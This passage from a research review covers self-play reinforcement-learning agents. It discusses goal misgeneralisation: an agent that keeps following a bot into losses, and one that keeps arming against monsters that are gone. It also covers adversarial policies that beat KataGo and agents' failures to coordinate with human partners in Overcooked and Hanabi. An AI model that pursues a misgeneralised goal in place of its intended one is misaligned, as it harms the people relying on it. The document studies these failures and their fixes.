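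Even with that control, the test would measure skill. The human was the agent's team-mate and wanted the same result, and the agent had always had a reason to support its team-mates. Jaderberg and colleagues never gave an agent a choice between helping a human and winning.

### Following a partner into losses

The clearest of these cases of a misgeneralised goal involves a partner rather than an opponent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the case. The agent, which comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022), was built to learn by watching others.

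The agent moves through a bumpy 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It earns +1 for each sphere that comes next in the order and −1 for a wrong one. The program draws the order at random for each game and doesn't show it to the agent. With five spheres, the agent has a one in twelve chance of guessing an order that works. In training, the agent was often joined by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The bot sometimes vanished from view, so the agent did best if it followed the bot and remembered the route.

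The agent trained with a bot that never learned, so this isn't self-play. The agent earned rewards only for its own visits to spheres, not for following the bot. But the designers did add a training term that made its network predict where the bot was, to draw the agent's attention to it. Without this term, the agent failed to learn the task.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though its input included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. Unlike a wrestler that cannot tell that the bout has been called off, this agent received a signal every time the bot led it to the wrong sphere. Ideally, it would have followed the bot until the first mistake and then looked for the right order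 itself.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which was a loss of skill. When it followed the anti-expert, it still got round obstacles and kept up with its partner, so it had kept its skills and was using them to pursue the goal of following.

This reading is open to some doubt. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do, because they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if a little extra training would be enough. Here the agent would have had to find the right order without help, and given its training, it may not have been able to.

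The agent's designers measured its reliance on the expert with the formula

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT near 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has a CT near 0.75, and one that also remembers perfectly has a CT near 1. In a small world that never changed, the agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experiment, at which point CT fell back towards 0. For their best agent, the designers prevented this last step by making the worlds harder as it improved, and CT stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85. If the agent never outscores the expert, CT can't exceed 1 − A_solo/E, so alone it was earning at most about a quarter of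 the expert's score.

So the agent may not have been good at finding the order by itself. But it could have avoided most of its losses if it had stopped walking into spheres after a run of penalties, which takes no skill at exploring. That is why "it had learned to follow" still seems a better description than "it didn't know how to do better". The agent that had learned to experiment might well have abandoned the anti-expert, so it would be interesting to compare the two.

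With a human partner, this failure would be one of too much deference. The agent also followed recordings of human players, so it would presumably copy a person's honest mistake instead of correcting it, and both would lose. Such deference is far from a wish to beat the other player, but it does show that training can attach an agent's goal to another player who has always behaved in one way. When an expert is always right, following it works as well as visiting the right spheres. Likewise, when an opponent's loss is always the agent's gain, thwarting the opponent might work as well as scoring points. However, spite in the sense of Macé and colleagues depends on what the other player wants, while following depends only on where the partner goes, and nothing in this experiment required the agent to represent what its partner wanted.

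A simpler experiment by Shah and colleagues is more relevant to the worry about competition. In a small grid world, an agent earns +1 for each apple it collects and −1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. In these longer games, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters fairly early. The agent still collected shields at the expense of apples, although fewer than if it had always preferred shields. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

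The monsters were part of the environment, not learning agents. Shah and colleagues also designed the example to produce the failure, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. But it does show, on a small scale, an agent that keeps arming itself after its enemies have gone. The fix was also simple, because the designers knew that the agent's training had lacked time without monsters. For the agent that followed the anti-expert, its designers likewise suggest training with a wider range of partners, so that it learns whom to follow. As with CoinRun, though, designers have to know in advance which kinds of variety in training will matter.

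### Losing to unfamiliar opponents

An agent trained by self-play can also do badly with a newcomer because its skill is narrower than it looked. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of the Capture the Flag agents on one complicated map. After six hours, they were winning consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games.

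Go programs have shown the same weakness. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It usually won by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several defences in 2024, but newly trained adversaries overcame them. KataGo failed to win these games, but nothing in them suggests that it had stopped trying to.

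*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a sharper collapse. Two agents move around a grid of 100 tiles and paint the tiles they stand on. They can also lock a tile permanently, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. One agent won 73.5% of its games against a randomly moving opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Meanwhile, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, so anyone tracking only that figure would have missed the decline.

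Singh attributes this to the two agents adapting to each other's particular habits and reaching a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. They plausibly did adapt to each other, but they can't have reached an equilibrium of the contest itself. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy would win at least half the time against random play, counting a draw as half a win. Either the agents had not reached an equilibrium, or they had reached one in a slightly different game. The training reward gave 1 for winning, but also 0.1 for each tile gained and 0.5 for each new lock, and these bonuses meant the game was no longer zero-sum. A loss of competence seems the likelier explanation, because locked tiles also count towards victory, though the agent could have learned to play for locks instead of wins, which would be a problem with its goal.

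Replacing the training partner with a random opponent in a fifth of the games brought the average win rate against random play to 77.1% over ten training runs, with runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The evidence for the collapse appears to come from a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. The general problem is better established, as Bansal and colleagues had already found that wrestlers trained for a very long time could beat their usual opponent but did poorly against opponents from other runs. Training with a pool of three policies helped the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the four-legged ones.

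Training against more varied opponents can restore an agent's lost skill without changing its goal. Even a Go program that no adversary could beat would still not have been trained to take its opponent's welfare into account.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared agents that differed only in whether they had trained in a contest. A small grid world would be enough for a first attempt. Suppose each object in it carries two visible numbers, the points it gives to the agent that collects it and the points it gives to the other player. The researchers could then train three groups of agents with the same network, for the same number of games:

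| Group | The two numbers in training | What training favours | Weight on the other's payoff (w) that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Always cancel out | Own score | Anything below 1 |
| Mixed-motive | Vary independently | Own score | Near 0 |
| Ranked | Vary independently | Lead over one rival | Near −1 |

With learning switched off, each agent would meet a new partner and face the choice from the earlier illustration, between an object worth 3 points to each player and one worth 2 to the agent alone. During zero-sum training, the two players' payoffs carry the same information, just as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. An agent could therefore learn to look for high numbers on its own side, which would lead it to the object worth 3 to each, or for low numbers on the other player's side, which would lead it to the object that leaves its partner with nothing. Because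 both numbers are visible, a choice that harms the partner couldn't be explained by a lack of information that the game had changed.

The researchers could also estimate the weight, w, by varying the points. If an agent chooses two objects equally often, one worth a points to itself and b to its partner and the other worth c and d, then w = (a − c)/(d − b). For the two objects above, this gives the earlier threshold of −1/3.

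The experiment would need to check skill, for example with choices in which only the agent's own points differ. Each group would also need many training runs, in case agents with the same training learn different goals. Training some agents on the contests first and others on the mixed-motive games first, then switching them, would show whether early competition has a lasting effect. The experiment could pair each agent with a copy of itself, an agent from another run or a human, in case the agents are considerate only to their own kind.

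If the zero-sum agents passed the skill check but were more likely than the mixed-motive agents to leave their partners with nothing, that would be direct evidence that competition can produce a goal that conflicts with cooperation. If only the ranked agents did this, the danger would come from how designers select agents, and ordinary self-play would look less worrying.

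## Why do self-play agents coordinate badly with humans who want the same outcome?

Self-play agents can coordinate badly with people without having learned a wrong goal. Researchers have much stronger evidence for these coordination failures than for goal conflicts, because they have repeatedly had people and agents play games together and measured their scores.

### An opponent's mistakes and a partner's mistakes

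In a two-player zero-sum game, the worst-case guarantee that comes with an equilibrium means that a weak opponent's mistakes can't hurt the agent. To see why, call the agent's equilibrium policy a* and the opponent's b*, and write u(a, b) for the agent's average score when it plays a and the other player plays b. At an equilibrium, b* is a best response to a*. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is whatever leaves the agent with the least, so for any other policy b

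u(a*, b) ≥ u(a*, b*).

The agent's equilibrium score is therefore the lowest average it can get against anyone. In a common-payoff game b* is still a best response to a*, but the partner now wants the agent's score to be high, so the inequality turns round:

u(a*, b) ≤ u(a*, b*).

When both players want the same outcome, the score an agent reaches in self-play is the highest it can get with that policy, and its score with a new partner can be any amount lower.

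Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competing and cooperating with two small games in which the agent moves first and a human second. In the zero-sum game, the agent goes right, where it gets 3 points if the human plays optimally and 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, the agent goes left because it expects the human to pick the branch worth 8 to both of them. If the human picks the other branch, both get 1, the worst result in the game. Carroll and colleagues suggest that agents that had never played against a human could still beat experts at Go and StarCraft because an opponent's mistakes help the agent in a zero-sum game.

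The zero-sum guarantee covers only two-player games and requires an actual equilibrium, which self-play finds only if it converges. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs could beat show that a superhuman program can still be some way from equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, an agent may not exploit its opponent's mistakes. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock.

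### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the coordination problem with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical, so the strangers can only guess, and they average 0.1 points.

Suppose that one lever now gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Two copies that train together in self-play will settle on one of the other nine, because they can agree on it and get the full reward. Which one they settle on varies by chance from run to run. If each of the nine is equally likely, agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers who both chose the 0.9 lever would get 0.9 every time. That lever would still be the better choice for strangers if its reward were lowered to anything above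 0.11.

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times. The self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate when paired with agents from other runs. More skill wouldn't have helped, since each agent already played perfectly with its training partner. Looking for an equilibrium doesn't help an agent choose a lever with a stranger either, because both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium for any of the ten levers.

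### How Other-Play finds the odd lever

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's states, observations and actions that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the levers that give the full reward is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever isn't, because their rewards differ.

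If J(π1, π2) is the average score when the players follow policies π1 and π2, self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π1, π2). Other-Play instead looks for the highest average of

J(π1, φ(π2))

over all symmetries φ, where φ(π2) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. Take the policy "always pull lever 3". Its relabelled partner pulls each of the nine full-price levers equally often, so the policy earns 1/9. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so "always pull the odd lever" earns 0.9. A policy that pulls the odd lever with probability q earns 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1.

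In larger games, the training program gives each player a separate random relabelling at the start of every game. The two copies then play the same game under different names, so a habit that depends on a name fails during training, when they can still unlearn it.

Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another learning rule, and no other such arrangement gives a higher expected score. The proof assumes that the players share no labels, but people use labels all the time. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York can look for each other at landmarks they both know. A person might well pick the odd lever because it stands out. But if ten identical levers were in a row, they might take the one at the end, and an Other-Play agent would have no reason to choose the same one.

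Designers also have to specify the symmetries for the method. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a wider set of symmetries, including equivalences that aren't simple relabellings.

### Overcooked with human partners

Walking round a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise is much like choosing between identical levers. Carroll and colleagues designed five small kitchens for their version of Overcooked, most of them to make coordination difficult:

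| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get past each other on a loop |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and serve it. Both players receive 20 points for each soup.

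To build a stand-in for a human, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 recordings per kitchen. They split these at random into two halves and trained a network on each half to predict what the person would do next, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network was the training partner for a "human-aware" agent, and the other took the human's place in the tests, so that the agent wasn't tested with the same model it had trained with.

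Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies. With the human model used for testing, they and agents from a population of three struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. Part of the drop arose because the human model played imperfectly, so no partner could have scored as much with it as with a perfect cook. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with that model to find out how much a partner could achieve. The self-play agents fell far short of that agent's score, while the human-aware agent came closer.

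Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent earned more than both the self-play and the population agents in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, a human paired with this agent also did better than two humans playing together.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way. The gap between agents was smaller with real people than with the human model, probably because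 people learned to keep clear and the model could not adapt.

Human-aware agents' advantage over self-play agents is less certain with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games because they were incomplete, the person did nothing, or the person mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the difference between human-aware and self-play agents just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the games with obstructive players don't test coordination, because those players no longer shared the agent's goal of making soup.

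A human-aware agent also needs a good model of humans. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained agents to handle many different kitchens and paired them with simulated humans. Agents that had practised with simple cloned models of humans did worse than self-play agents, but agents that had practised with better human models did better than both.

More recent agents still tend to score lower with people than with other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agent, and their teams generally scored lower than all-AI teams. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with the game. That may be right, but an inexperienced player's team can score low because the player is slow or because the player's habits don't match the agent's. A comparison like the one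 with the specially trained partner is needed to tell how much each contributes.

### Human partners in Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, leaves far more room for private conventions. The players build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each can see the other's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use a token to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings, which work only if the partner understands them.

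In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired. Hu and colleagues later found that one self-play agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives the game 120 symmetries (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them up. Two of the methods also trained the network to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

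| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at them would not have noticed the problem. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Other-Play shuffles the colours, which prevents a convention such as "blue means discard" but not one where a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". One of the Other-Play agents had learned this second convention.

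Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored about 21 with agents from other training runs, so its score with unfamiliar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) tested whether people also liked playing with the Other-Play agent, comparing it with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable.

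Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most. Three people reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", after the Other-Play agent failed to act on hints.

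Siu and colleagues think the poor coordination is partly due to the training assumption. An Other-Play agent expects a partner who is also prepared for strangers, whereas human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. Experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and they can't use that knowledge with a partner whose play they don't understand. Unlike the Other-Play agent, SmartBot uses common human conventions.

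The same group tested a wider range of agents with 241 participants in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). The team's score predicted people's ratings only weakly. Without an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.2, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. How well an agent played with unrelated AI agents was essentially no help in predicting the ratings.

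Visible blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that an agent's teamwork rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each percentage point increase in how often it discards cards known to be playable. That estimate should be read with some caution, because every agent except the random one made this mistake less than 1% of the time.

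People in the larger study also liked some learned agents, rating those trained by off-belief learning among the highest and above the Other-Play agent. Off-belief learning tries to keep agents from relying on conventions. At its lowest level, an agent acts only on what the game has established and doesn't infer anything from its partner's choices. Each higher level is trained to suit a partner from the level below.

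They also do well with human-like partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used more than 100,000 two-player games between people to train programs that play like humans, then paired various agents with these programs for 1,000 games each. A game lost through three wrong plays counted as zero.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
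| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| The human-like programs themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

Other-Play's mean score is well below its median, presumably because its teams often played well but sometimes lost all their points. The off-belief agent scored within two points of the human-like programs, although it trained on no human games. So an agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can still play with other partners.

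These partners were still programs that learned from members of one online community with shared conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the programs still need testing with people. People outside that community, such as a family playing at home, may be harder to partner with. But together with the ratings from real players, the results suggest that researchers have overcome much of the problem in Hanabi since 2020.

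### Private conventions and the agent's goal

Designers rewarded these agents for the outcome that people also wanted, and the agents earned high rewards with partners who shared their habits. The simplest explanation of their failures with humans is that they pursued the intended goal through conventions that nobody had taught the humans. Alternatively, the agents may have learned the wrong goal. For example, the self-play cook that ignored the bottom pot might have learned to value soup from the top pot.

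An experiment by Carroll and colleagues helps to show that agents can coordinate badly without having a faulty goal. Alongside the learning agents, they tested a planner, a program that calculates a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and recalculates it after every move. Its goal is certain because the programmers wrote it to deliver as many soups as possible. The planner scored even higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did, but its score collapsed with the human model, largely because it planned for a partner that moved much faster than people do. Its performance recovered when the researchers gave it the model's exact policy, which changed its predictions but not its goal.

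An agent can therefore fail a human badly while pursuing exactly what the human wants. The self-play cooks may not have learned the right goal, but their failures are little evidence that they learned a wrong one. A simple test would be to leave the cook alone with a finished soup in the bottom pot. If it served the soup, it probably didn't value only the top pot.

People's reactions are an equally unreliable guide to an agent's goal. The Hanabi player who said that the agent threw his information away was describing apparent indifference, but the agent's training had rewarded only their shared score. The cooking agents that pushed on until people gave way look selfish, but every collision lowered the agent's score as much as the human's.

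Good coordination wouldn't show how much an agent values its partner's score either, because perfect play in a common-payoff game is compatible with almost any weight on that score. The agent trained with off-belief learning could be indifferent to its partner's points and still be an excellent partner in Hanabi, where helping the human is always the best way to help itself.

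## Does training with varied or human-like partners make agents better partners for humans?

An agent trained only with copies of itself has encountered only one way of playing. Researchers have tried to address this by training agents with many different simulated partners, varying the task, and keeping the agents' play close to recorded human play. Each approach has produced agents that do better with people than plain self-play agents do. But in nearly all the work on varied partners and tasks, the simulated partners had exactly the same goal as the agent. Such training can teach an agent to adapt to a partner without giving it any reason to value what the partner wants.

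### Fictitious Co-Play

Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent learned from recordings of people, which are expensive to collect. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from simulated partners alone. Their algorithm, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train N agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed (the number that sets its network's starting values), so that they can settle on different conventions.
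2. Save frozen copies of each agent as it trains, called checkpoints. Keep the untrained network, the copy that scored about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent itself.
3. Train a new agent with all these partners. The program draws one at random for each game, and only the new agent learns.

Strouse and colleagues used N = 32, which gives 96 frozen partners. If J(π, πi) is the average score when the new agent's policy π plays with partner πi, the new agent looks for the π that maximises

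(1/96) · Σ J(π, πi).

The new agent trains with a pool of frozen partners, so it learns a best response to the whole pool. In ordinary population play, all the agents keep learning, and in a common-payoff game they tend to converge on one way of playing. Frozen partners don't change, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. It isn't told which partner it has drawn, but its network has a memory, so it can work this out from the partner's first moves.

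The checkpoints matter because an expert partner always does its share. An agent that has met only experts can learn to leave half the work to someone else. An untrained partner wanders about, and a half-trained one does some jobs and neglects others. With partners like these, the agent scores well only if it notices what isn't getting done and does it. Strouse and colleagues measured the effect by training a second agent with the 32 finished partners only. The table gives the average number of soups that each agent and its partner delivered per game:

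| Test partner | Trained with all checkpoints | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model of humans | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent trained with experts scored only 1.0, even though a cook can make and serve soup alone in most of the kitchens, because it had never needed to do so in training. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped less than including checkpoints, giving 7.0 soups with the human model, and combining the two was no better than using checkpoints alone. Raising N from 4 to 32 increased the score with the human model from 8.4 to 10.6, but raising it further to 128 added almost nothing.

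In the human trial, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with agents trained by every method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups. Its lead was 12.3 times the standard error over the self-play agent, 8.2 times over the population-play agent and 7.8 times over an agent trained with an imitation model of humans, all far more than chance would explain. People also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitation model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Leaving out the checkpoints again led to far fewer deliveries.

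Strouse and colleagues' agent also behaved differently from the self-play cooks that waited at one pot while the human filled the other. It used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while every other agent strongly favoured one. It also moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests that people blocked it less often. Human players spent much of their time standing still. Fully trained self-play agents rarely do that, but this agent had trained with weaker partners that behaved similarly.

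### Drawing partners from a wider range

Training partners from 32 different random seeds does not guarantee that they will learn 32 different conventions. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), Rui Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the first stage of training to give partners a bonus when the population's average policy has high entropy, meaning that it is hard to predict what a randomly chosen member will do next.

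In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measure how much partners differ from one another by taking the entropy of the population's average policy and subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies. Suppose half the partners always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise. The average policy is an even split, which has an entropy of one bit, and each individual policy has an entropy of zero, so the measure is 1. If every partner instead tosses a coin to choose a direction, the average policy is the same, but each individual policy also has an entropy of one bit, so the measure is 0.

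By this measure, maximum-entropy populations averaged 0.336 across five kitchens, only slightly more than the 0.309 of Fictitious Co-Play populations. In one kitchen, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners were practically duplicates, differing by just 0.005. Partners can also make different moves while following the same strategy. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and leave the agent with the same job.

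Any such population is also a fixed list of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a model that generates new partners, a method called GAMMA. The method starts with recordings of many games played by simulated partners or by people. One network, the encoder, compresses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers that summarise its style. A second network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from those numbers and from what has happened so far. Given 16 new numbers, the decoder can act as a partner that never appeared in the recordings, such as a blend of two that did. The agent being trained plays each game with a newly generated partner and learns from their shared score. If some human recordings are available, the new numbers can be chosen mostly from the range that the encoder gives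 for human players.

Liang and colleagues tested the result with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can cook onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the pot. These are some of the average scores:

| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
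| GAMMA, modelled on the Fictitious Co-Play population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, modelled on the maximum-entropy population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation model of humans | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, with simulated partners and human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The ranking of the methods depends a good deal on the kitchen. In Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA raised the score of the best agent trained on a simulated population from 64 to 88, but the older method of training with an imitation model of humans reached 85 there. Even the version of GAMMA that used human recordings wasn't significantly better than this (p = 0.43). In Counter Circuit, the imitation model did much worse, but GAMMA's gain over the maximum-entropy population wasn't significant (p = 0.64).

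Studies also disagree on whether Fictitious Co-Play works better than training with an imitation model. It did in Strouse and colleagues' trial, but it did worse in both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens. Each group gave the losing method less data or fewer training partners than the other group did. Strouse and colleagues trained their imitation model on half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Liang and colleagues had 15 recordings for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for the new kitchen. For Fictitious Co-Play, Liang and colleagues trained 8 self-play partners instead of 32. These results don't show whether simulated partners can replace human data in general.

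A generative model also can't add strategies that are missing from the population it models. Liang and colleagues tried a third kind of population, whose members learn conventions that clash with one another's. None of its members used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, and the agent trained with them scored only 27 with people. Training with a generative model of the same population raised the score to 35, but there was still no strategy that involved tomatoes.

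### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) returns to plain self-play with a single partner and varies the task instead. The first experiment is a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", but a new partner may have learned the reverse. Jha and colleagues changed the positions of the squares and the agents' starting positions in every game. This makes "go up" unreliable, but "take the square that the other player isn't heading for" still works. On a layout kept out of training, with partners from other training runs, these agents earned 0.931 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.955 for a perfectly adaptable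 partner.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens, and kept the five standard ones out of training. They tested several kinds of agent in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in all of them, as did agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. Jha and colleagues think that single-kitchen agents learn sequences such as walking to the third cell from the left and interacting, instead of the general task of cooking and delivering soup.

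Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. They scored lower than E3T agents trained in those kitchens, but people rated them as better partners than the E3T agents, and they had the fewest collisions. The researchers noticed that the cross-environment agents tended to get out of people's way even when this probably lowered the score.

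An agent could learn to keep out of its partner's way because collisions waste both players' time in almost any kitchen, which lowers the score. It could then keep doing so in situations where it no longer helps the score. If so, the habit is a minor case of misgeneralisation, though people like it and it could look like consideration for them.

Changing the task doesn't always prevent private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested cross-environment agents in a game where two players must both go to the same goal, out of two. The agents did well when only the goals moved. When their partners were also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, which varies both partners and tasks. In this method, the researchers train several self-play agents across many generated kitchens and save early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then train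 a new agent with all of these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without predicting its partner's move. When Zhang and colleagues removed this prediction task, scores with separately trained agents clearly fell.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and cross-environment self-play. People also rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating. Yet its training partners were the least varied of the four populations compared, as measured by entropy, with an average of 0.299. The gain must come partly from the changing kitchens and the prediction task, so it isn't good evidence that the most varied partners produce the best agent.

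The agent adapts to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to finish the upper pot so that at least one soup gets cooked. A simple classifier could also identify the partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, those it placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with Overcooked.

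### Partners who want something else

All the partners so far had trained to deliver as much soup as possible, but people may not play that way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen that accepts onion and tomato soup, but where the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the paper's Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, because that was faster. When the resulting agent met a partner who carried tomatoes to the pot, it added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

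Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play, adds partners with other preferences:

1. The program draws a random private reward for a partner by assigning positive or negative points to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup.
2. It trains this partner alongside a second agent. The partner maximises its private reward, and the second agent maximises the game's own score.
3. After many such runs, it compares how often each event occurs in the partners' games and drops the partners that behave alike.
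4. It trains the final agent with the remaining partners. This agent maximises the game's own score and can't see its partner's private reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium of the two-player game under some private reward. The proof does not cover people who adapt to the agent, as many do. In practice, their method scored higher than its competitors with models of humans, with hand-written partners and with real people, who also rated it the most helpful.

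Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy populations, GAMMA and cross-environment training all use one shared reward, so both players get the same score in every game. Training is therefore compatible with almost any value of w, the weight an agent puts on the other player's payoff. Adding partners gives the agent more habits and skill levels to recognise, but it would not narrow the range of w, however many were added, because the two scores would still be equal.

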